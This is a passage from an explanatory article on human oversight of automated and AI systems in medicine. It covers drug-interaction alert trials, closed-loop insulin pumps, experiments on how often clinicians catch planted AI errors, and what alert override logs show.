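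Better displays might reduce the losses. NASA lecture slides argue that designers can keep the benefits of automation and improve people's response to its failures by making its workings visible. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display made a difference, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

### A drug alert that was hard to refuse

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists used to phone clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed both. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a stronger measure in a randomized trial. They published the trial in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

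When a clinician in the trial ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, a window said that the system could not process the order. The clinician could override this by phoning the pharmacist, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospital, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because overriding it was deliberately inconvenient. An ordinary alert is advice, and the order goes through if the clinician dismisses it. This system blocked the order automatically unless the clinician took one of those two steps.

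The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual phone call from a pharmacist. They defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the phone-call group that would have set off the alert.

The measure's ten-minute limit may have favoured the alert, which appeared at once, whereas a pharmacist had to see the order and make a call. The measure also did not account for whether the patient needed the drug, so a clinician who gave up on a necessary prescription counted as a success.

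The researchers checked every month for unintended effects and found four patients who had gone without a drug they needed. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical because it thought the alert was certain to work and the control group would miss out.

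The trial did not measure how much harm the drug combination caused, so it cannot show whether the alert did more good than harm. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, but they dropped 111. The alert therefore led them to drop about 85 more orders and caused four delays, or one delay for every 21 extra orders dropped. Leaving aside the clinicians' time, the alert did more good than harm if each extra dropped order prevented, on average, more than about a twentieth of the harm caused by the average delay. Strom and Schinnar write that measuring the combination's harm would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, four of whom had a delay, so delays were more common per patient than per alert.

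The effect weakened with time. Clinicians gave the desired response most often in the first three months and steadily less often after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. The hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients reported better outcomes. The exceptions it mentions include the Pennsylvania delays and an increase in surgical infections after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Both alerts worked against a treatment that some patients needed.

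An alert can also require a response without blocking any action. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a statistical model identified patients who might be at risk of suicide, and researchers compared an alert that interrupted the clinician with one that did not. Clinicians could not overlook the interrupting alert, but they still decided whether to screen the patient. They chose to screen far more often with that alert, and documented an assessment in 22% of those encounters, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

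Interruptions become a greater burden as their number grows. TechTarget, reporting on a review of hard stops, notes that researchers in one study thought clinicians accepted the alerts because there were so few. The reviewers also recommended involving users throughout design, because systems not tested with users are more likely to cause new errors.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, which in severe cases leaves a person unable to act without help. Too little lets glucose rise and may cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An insulin pump delivers a small background dose continuously, and the wearer adds a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals.

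A sensor-augmented pump is an advisory system. Its glucose sensor shows the current level and sounds alarms, and the wearer decides whether to change the insulin dose. A closed-loop system has the same kind of sensor, but software adjusts the dose. Most closed-loop systems are "hybrid", which means the wearer still has to give a bolus at meals.

In the cleanest comparison, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues, 2018), 86 people aged six and over used the same model of pump, sensor and glucose meter for 12 weeks of ordinary life. For 46 of them, an algorithm on a smartphone also set the background insulin dose every ten minutes. The other 40 adjusted it themselves, after extra training in how to use the sensor readings. This second group also had to keep their pumps' automatic low-glucose cut-offs disabled, so that the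 trial would compare doses set by an algorithm with doses set by people. The closed-loop group did have a cut-off, which may explain part of its advantage in avoiding low glucose.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a longer trial, which followed 168 patients aged 14 to 71 for six months. Their closed-loop system could also give correction boluses by itself. The comparison is less exact because patients in the control group who already had a pump kept using it. In both trials, the main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

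| | Tauschmann and colleagues, closed loop | Control | Brown and colleagues, closed loop | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46 | 40 | 112 | 56 |
| Time in target range | 65% | 54% | 71% | 59% |
| In range by day | 59% | 53% | 70% | 59% |
| In range by night | 77% | 56% | 76% | 59% |
| Time below range | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
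| Unscheduled contacts or visits | 69 | 17 | 68 | 13 |

In both trials, patients with the closed loop spent about 2.6 more hours a day in range. They also spent less time with low glucose, so the improvement did not come from giving too much insulin. In a smaller trial, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used each system for 12 days, and time in range was 69% with the closed loop and 61% without it.

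The record on adverse events is good but short. Tauschmann and colleagues did not attribute the ketoacidosis in their trial to the algorithm, because it followed a failure of the tubing that delivers the insulin. They recorded 13 other adverse events in people with the closed loop and three in people without it, and judged that the treatment had caused none of them. The two closed-loop groups in the table used their systems for a combined total of about 67 patient-years without severe hypoglycaemia. By the rule of three that Lijo uses for error rates, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5 cases per 100 patient-years. Tauschmann and colleagues had also excluded people with a recent severe episode, who may be most at risk from a wrong dose.

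Automation also brought extra work, including unscheduled contacts. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, 37 of the 68 extra visits were to collect supplies and 28 were for device problems. Tauschmann and colleagues blame the number of separate devices in their system, because the devices sometimes lost connection with each other.

A software error in the trial by Brown and colleagues shows how a system that acts can go wrong for many people at once. In certain circumstances, the error stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or caused an unneeded bolus when delivery restarted. Nobody suffered serious harm. The researchers suspended the automatic mode, and 33 patients returned to controlling their pumps by hand for up to four weeks until an update arrived. The results in the table include those weeks.

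Fully automated systems also dose insulin for meals. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, a 2021 trial with 26 people who had type 2 diabetes and needed dialysis, glucose was in a narrower target range, from 5.6 to 10.0 mmol/L, 53% of the time with the system and 38% without it. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, from 2023, reports a much larger difference in the usual range, 66% against 32%. These trials are weaker evidence about advice and action than the earlier ones because they compared the systems with standard insulin therapy. The differences therefore include any benefit from the new equipment as well as from the automatic decisions.

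In these trials, software that adjusted insulin did better than people who adjusted it with the help of a sensor. None of the trials tested a closed loop in which a person approved each dose, so we don't know from them whether some lighter form of review would improve on the software alone.

### Why the pump did better than the alert

Reviewing every dose beforehand would be impractical. Software that recalculates every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day. If each took 30 seconds to approve, the wearer would spend 72 minutes a day on approvals, including some during the night. Automation also helped most at night. Based on figures from Tauschmann and colleagues, the closed loop added about 1.7 hours in range during the eight hours after midnight and about 0.9 hours during the other sixteen. Both groups had the same sensor readings at night, but wearers could make little use of them while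 asleep.

The hospital alert had no such advantage. Doctors and pharmacists were awake and able to deal with the order, and blocking it delayed treatment for some patients who needed the drug at once.

Each automatic decision about insulin is also small. For a 70-kilogram adult at the closed-loop group's average doses, the background insulin is about 0.2 units every ten minutes. The boluses, if spread over three meals, are about 8 units each, or 35 times as much. So in this trial the software made many small decisions and left the few large ones to the wearer. Nobody can take back delivered insulin, but the software can deliver less in the next ten minutes.

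It can do that because the sensor keeps measuring the result. If the dose was too low for any reason, glucose rises and the software responds. The hospital system apparently had no comparable signal when a patient went without a necessary drug, and two of the delays lasted three days.

Both systems also met situations that the software could not handle alone. A glucose sensor registers a meal only after glucose has started to rise, and insulin takes time to work, so hybrid systems rely on the wearer to give the meal dose. The wearer knows about the meal in advance and has a routine way to act on it. The drug alert let clinicians bypass it quickly for only one foreseen exception, the prevention of pneumonia, and they used that option seven times. Its message also included instructions for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic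 first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. The trial does not establish that the wording caused them, but the warfarin instructions did not cover patients who needed both drugs.

Returning to manual control was easier with the pump. Tauschmann and colleagues trained the closed-loop group to switch between automatic and ordinary operation, and the automatic mode ran for a median of 71% of the time. When the software error forced patients in the other trial back to manual control, they could keep using the same pump and sensor.

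They also knew how to manage without the automation. Tauschmann and colleagues accepted only people who had used a pump for at least three months, and most patients in the trial by Brown and colleagues had used one before. That may be why the return to manual control went better than you would expect from the lumberjack effect. Someone who has never set a dose without the software could find the same four weeks much harder.

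## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The trials of drug alerts and insulin pumps compared whole arrangements, so they could not isolate the catch rate (d in the break-even formula). Researchers can estimate it by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers correct. Most of these experiments have used doctors as the reviewers.

### Planted errors

In the experiment closest to everyday office review, 20 primary care physicians were given 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Biro and colleagues published the study in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked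 urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that took edits as a sign of careful review would overestimate how many errors its doctors caught. The experiment had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show whether doctors working without a draft would also have overlooked the clot.

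Even doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate the output of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and half received a version with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with the errors and 90.5% in the other group.

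These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with faulty advice still named the right diagnosis in about 54% to 62% of the faulty cases, depending on whether one uses the adjusted or the raw difference. This rate is well above the 33% for patient messages, but it includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. All participants had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

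Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps determine the patient's follow-up care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

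*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, does include that comparison. It tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final 60 cases included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. But when the AI wrongly marked a normal image, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these images, compared with 21% alone. Readers can inspect a wrong mark, but no mark directs them to a cancer the AI missed. The eye-tracker recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the images with missed cancers.

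| Experiment | Reviewers who saw errors | Wrong outputs | Comparison | Right despite a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 | None | 33% |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 trial | 22 trained physicians | 3 of 6 | 22 physicians with unaltered advice | 54–62% (estimated) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Same radiologists, correct suggestions | 20%, 25% or 46%, by experience |
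| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60, including 14 missed cancers | Same readers without AI | 39% of missed cancers |

The last column mixes several measures, so averaging it would mean little. If catch rates range roughly from 20% to 62%, the invoice clerk's break-even error rate would range from about 1.7% down to 0.6%, with the other costs unchanged. At the 33% catch rate in the experiment with patient messages, it would be about 1%.

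Not every missed error results from trusting the AI, because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI tool displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the physician never saw. When the tool's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and physicians who did not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Seeing the suggestion can therefore account for at most about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and with so few cases even that difference could be chance. Overall, the tool helped physicians include the right diagnosis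 in their list of up to three, which they did 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. A reviewer would therefore not necessarily be more alert when checking a junior colleague's draft than when checking an AI's.

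### Correct answers that reviewers spoil

False corrections, where a reviewer replaces a correct suggestion with a wrong one, are easy to overlook in an experiment that reports only how people respond to planted errors. The mammography experiment includes the figures needed to estimate them. When the suggested category was right, inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong one 20.3% of the time, about the same rate at which they corrected wrong suggestions (19.8%). Very experienced radiologists chose a wrong category for 17.7% of correct suggestions and corrected 45.5% of wrong ones.

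Correct suggestions are more common than wrong ones, so the two rates have very different effects on overall accuracy. Applied to the 40 test images, they imply that inexperienced radiologists replaced about 5.7 of the 28 correct suggestions with wrong answers and corrected about 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones. That gives an overall accuracy of about 62%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion and about 71% for the very experienced group. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for copying. However, the radiologists might well have deferred more to a system that was so rarely wrong. The experiment also counted every departure from the reference category as an error, although some matter little to the patient.

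The tolerable rate of false corrections falls as the AI improves. Suppose that a false correction does as much damage as an error and the reviewer's time is free. A reviewer who catches a third of errors then does more good than harm only if they spoil less than 2.9% of correct outputs when the AI is wrong 8% of the time, or less than 0.7% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

Hospital records suggest that false corrections may occur in practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In some cases, the radiologist diagnosed a clot when the AI had found none. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the second scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false corrections, but treatment may also have cleared real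 clots before the second scan. In addition, only 3.8% of all patients whose first scan the AI had read had another scan within 30 days.

### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Combining a person with an AI is worthwhile for accuracy only if the pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

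People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team tested both situations using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score, because they rejected about four more correct AI answers than wrong ones per hundred reviews.

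Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This complicates human review, because companies are most tempted to deploy an AI where it already outperforms the staff who would check it. The finding applies fairly directly to advisory systems, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis.

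These experiments predate most current models, but the losses also appeared in a much larger and almost entirely separate set of experiments, all with generative AI. There had been some reason to expect them to disappear, since the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes. The larger set comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October 2026. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand. The results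 also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

The best-known trial with physicians is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues) tested 50 US physicians in late 2023. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. The trial did not test why physicians failed to benefit from a model that outscored them. The fact-checking experiment described earlier had a similar result with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although its figures for people working with that model were projections.

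Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency to underweight AI in a separate experiment.

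This is compatible with the planted-error studies, in which people trusted the AI too much, because the same reviewer can make both kinds of mistake. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer accepts 80% of its answers without being able to tell which are right. The reviewer rejects 19 correct answers and only one of the five wrong ones. Missing four of the five errors makes the reviewer far too trusting by the catch rate, yet accepting every answer would give higher total accuracy. The reviewer needs a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because urging them to be more sceptical or more trusting would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other.

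Another option is to divide the work between people and AI. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled separate parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that also differed in other ways. Their earlier analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose a similar division for radiology, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They argue that neither full integration nor full automation is best on current evidence.

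### Why people miss rare errors

In Lijo's model, a reviewer who wants to save time checks less when errors are rare, because there is less to gain. Rarity also affects people who are trying to find everything. When they search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, they miss a larger share of targets if targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Searchers change their behavior in two main ways when targets are rare. They learn from experience when to stop looking, so after searching hundreds of harmless suitcases they stop sooner. They also demand more evidence before reporting a target, because the last fifty suspicious shapes were all harmless items such as hairdryers. A physician who has read 200 sound drafts in a row could easily develop both habits, skimming the next draft faster and dismissing an odd phrase as a matter of style.

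Biro and colleagues suggest, in a passage that Medical Economics quotes, that their physicians may similarly have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Yet 22% of those drafts contained errors, far more than a clinic would tolerate for long. If a few good drafts in a row are enough to lower vigilance, the catch rate could be well below a third in a clinic where only one draft in a hundred is wrong. None of the planted-error experiments above varied the error rate, so they can't show how far the catch rate would fall. The effect found in visual search may also differ in size when people review text.

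Omissions are especially hard to find when they are rare. *For the record* points out that finding an omission in an AI-written clinical note means recognizing that something is missing. The draft about the child with ketoacidosis contained plausible advice about stomach viruses and no false statement that would stand out. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the error.

### What raises the catch rate

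Reviewers are often advised to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This gives the AI's suggestion less chance to shape their first impression, and any disagreement shows them which cases to examine again. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used this order with 28 physicians, each of whom diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases. The physicians gave one diagnosis after reading the admission record, a second after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after seeing the model's reasoning.

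Less experienced physicians improved significantly with the AI's help, while specialists did not. When the model's list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before, so making their own diagnosis first did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. Since every physician followed the same order, the experiment can't show whether they would have made more mistakes if they had seen the AI's answer first. The method also saves no work, because the person does the whole task every time. It makes more sense for a few high-stakes cases than for a queue of routine messages.

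The evidence is stronger for signalling to reviewers which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

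In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. A gain of 7.6 is roughly half of that, although the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The light probably did more to help them identify particular errors, since the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases. But the researchers inserted those errors, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when it should be red.

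A confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers marked as 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. Poor calibration may be why showing confidence has not reliably worked. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. A high score on a wrong answer can make results worse by leading the reviewer to skip a check.

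Reviewers also do better when they can check an answer quickly. Sánchez proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen for the doctor to check. In a trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A diagnosis written in fluent prose gives the physician no single spot to check, so they have to go through much the same reasoning as for an independent diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another recent review, similarly reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

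Two results from ordinary clinical work suggest that reviewers can catch a much higher share of errors than they did in the experiments with patient messages and mammograms. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians, who could compare the label directly with the tracing, rejected it in three-quarters of cases, but 10% of cases still led to unnecessary drug treatment. *For the record* reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors by almost nine-tenths, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a clinician who dictated a note knows what it should contain. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom have both advantages.

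### When explanations help

Explanations may make AI answers quicker to check, but how much they help depends on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each to diagnose. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but each of these two gains could be due to chance.

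Radiologists were more likely to repeat GPT-4's errors when they saw its list of five ranked diagnoses. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was also wrong. With only the single diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. Seeing five ranked possibilities may give radiologists the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

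Step-by-step reasoning, however, was no better than the bare diagnosis at protecting radiologists from a wrong answer. They followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning. Part of the improvement in accuracy probably came from the AI itself, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the bare diagnosis, while the first item on its list was right in 65%. After adjusting for whether the AI was right, Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. The figures on how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven such diagnoses in each group, so they are weaker evidence than the number of radiologists might suggest.

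The pooled evidence is mixed too. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but the baseline was people working alone, and gains over that baseline can rise even if people catch no more of the AI's errors. Sánchez also points out that many explanations are approximations produced after the answer and may not reflect how the model reached it. A plausible explanation of this kind can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. For a reviewer checking a dose, a link to the relevant line of the prescribing guide would be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because the reviewer could compare the AI's dose with the guide's.

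### What simulations leave out

The high error rates in these experiments exaggerate how much harm automation bias does. In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations given to one group contained errors, and the group's score fell by 14 points. If only 2% of recommendations had been wrong and physicians had been equally easy to mislead, the score would have fallen by about 0.6 points. But high error rates may also inflate the share of errors that reviewers catch. Someone who has already noticed two mistakes in a session will probably examine the next answer more closely, whereas a reviewer in a real clinic may go weeks without seeing a mistake.

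Participants also know that researchers will score their answers, and they have only six cases or 18 messages to review. Both should make them more careful than usual. But a mistake in a simulation harms nobody, which gives them less reason to be careful. A family doctor at work may also remember that a patient recently had surgery, and so recognize a blood clot that the AI's draft missed. The planted-error studies provide no way to measure the net effect of these differences.

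Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Catching a typo in a drug name takes a different kind of attention from catching a missed case of ketoacidosis, so a different set of four errors could have produced a very different catch rate. Recruiting more doctors would not solve this problem, because each experiment would still test only a few errors.

Finally, a session of an hour or two can't show how people change over months of use. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

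## What override records show in clinical decision support

For more than two decades, prescribing software has recorded what clinicians do after each drug alert. These logs cover real patients on ordinary working days, which the experiments could not. But like the radiologists' falling rejection rate, they show only what people did, so someone still has to judge whether each response was right.

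### From the order to the log

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril develops heart failure, and the physician orders spironolactone, another drug that can raise potassium. The software uses a database of rules to check the new order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results. One rule lists the two drugs as a risky pair, so an alert opens that names them, describes the danger, and lets the physician cancel or continue. Many systems prompt anyone who continues to select or type a reason. The log stores the alert, the choice and any reason given, and counts an override if the order goes ahead.

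A log can record an override even when the prescriber acts on the warning. For example, a physician may respond to an alert by starting with a low dose and booking a potassium test for the following week, but the log shows an override with the reason "will monitor". Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that this was one of the two most common reasons. Another reason was that the prescriber would adjust the dose as recommended.

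Definitions of an override also vary. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) counted a dismissal, a limited response or no response as an override. Override rates for pop-ups that block the screen are therefore hard to compare with those for reminders that a clinician can ignore.

### Similar override rates, different meanings

Prescribers override most warnings about drug interactions. In the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so a hospital can't tell from the average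 override rate whether its prescribers are ignoring good warnings or bad ones. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by having pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and apply criteria drawn from guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Much of this variation comes from differences in the type of alert. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, compared several types in the same group of outpatient practices. The last two columns of the table combine its override rates with its reviewers' judgements.

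| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Right overrides per 100 alerts | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 9 | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 7 | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 31 | 48 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 23 | 5 |
| Preferred drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 48 | 37 |

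Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but wrong overrides were about eleven times as common for the kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates would miss this difference.

Clinicians are often right to override drug allergy alerts, because the recorded allergy is out of date or the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) argues that these false alarms add to alert fatigue by making overriding a habit.

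Prescribers also see some alerts that they have already responded to. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts that warn about common painkillers based on a patient's genes. The alerts appeared for refills as well as new prescriptions, and prescribers were more likely to override each further alert. They accepted more alerts when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription, so the paper suggests letting them "snooze" the alert for a year.

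Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check the drugs a patient was taking before admission. The reminder interrupts physicians who open the task before the pharmacists have done their part, so overriding it is sensible.

### How harm depends on the wrong overrides

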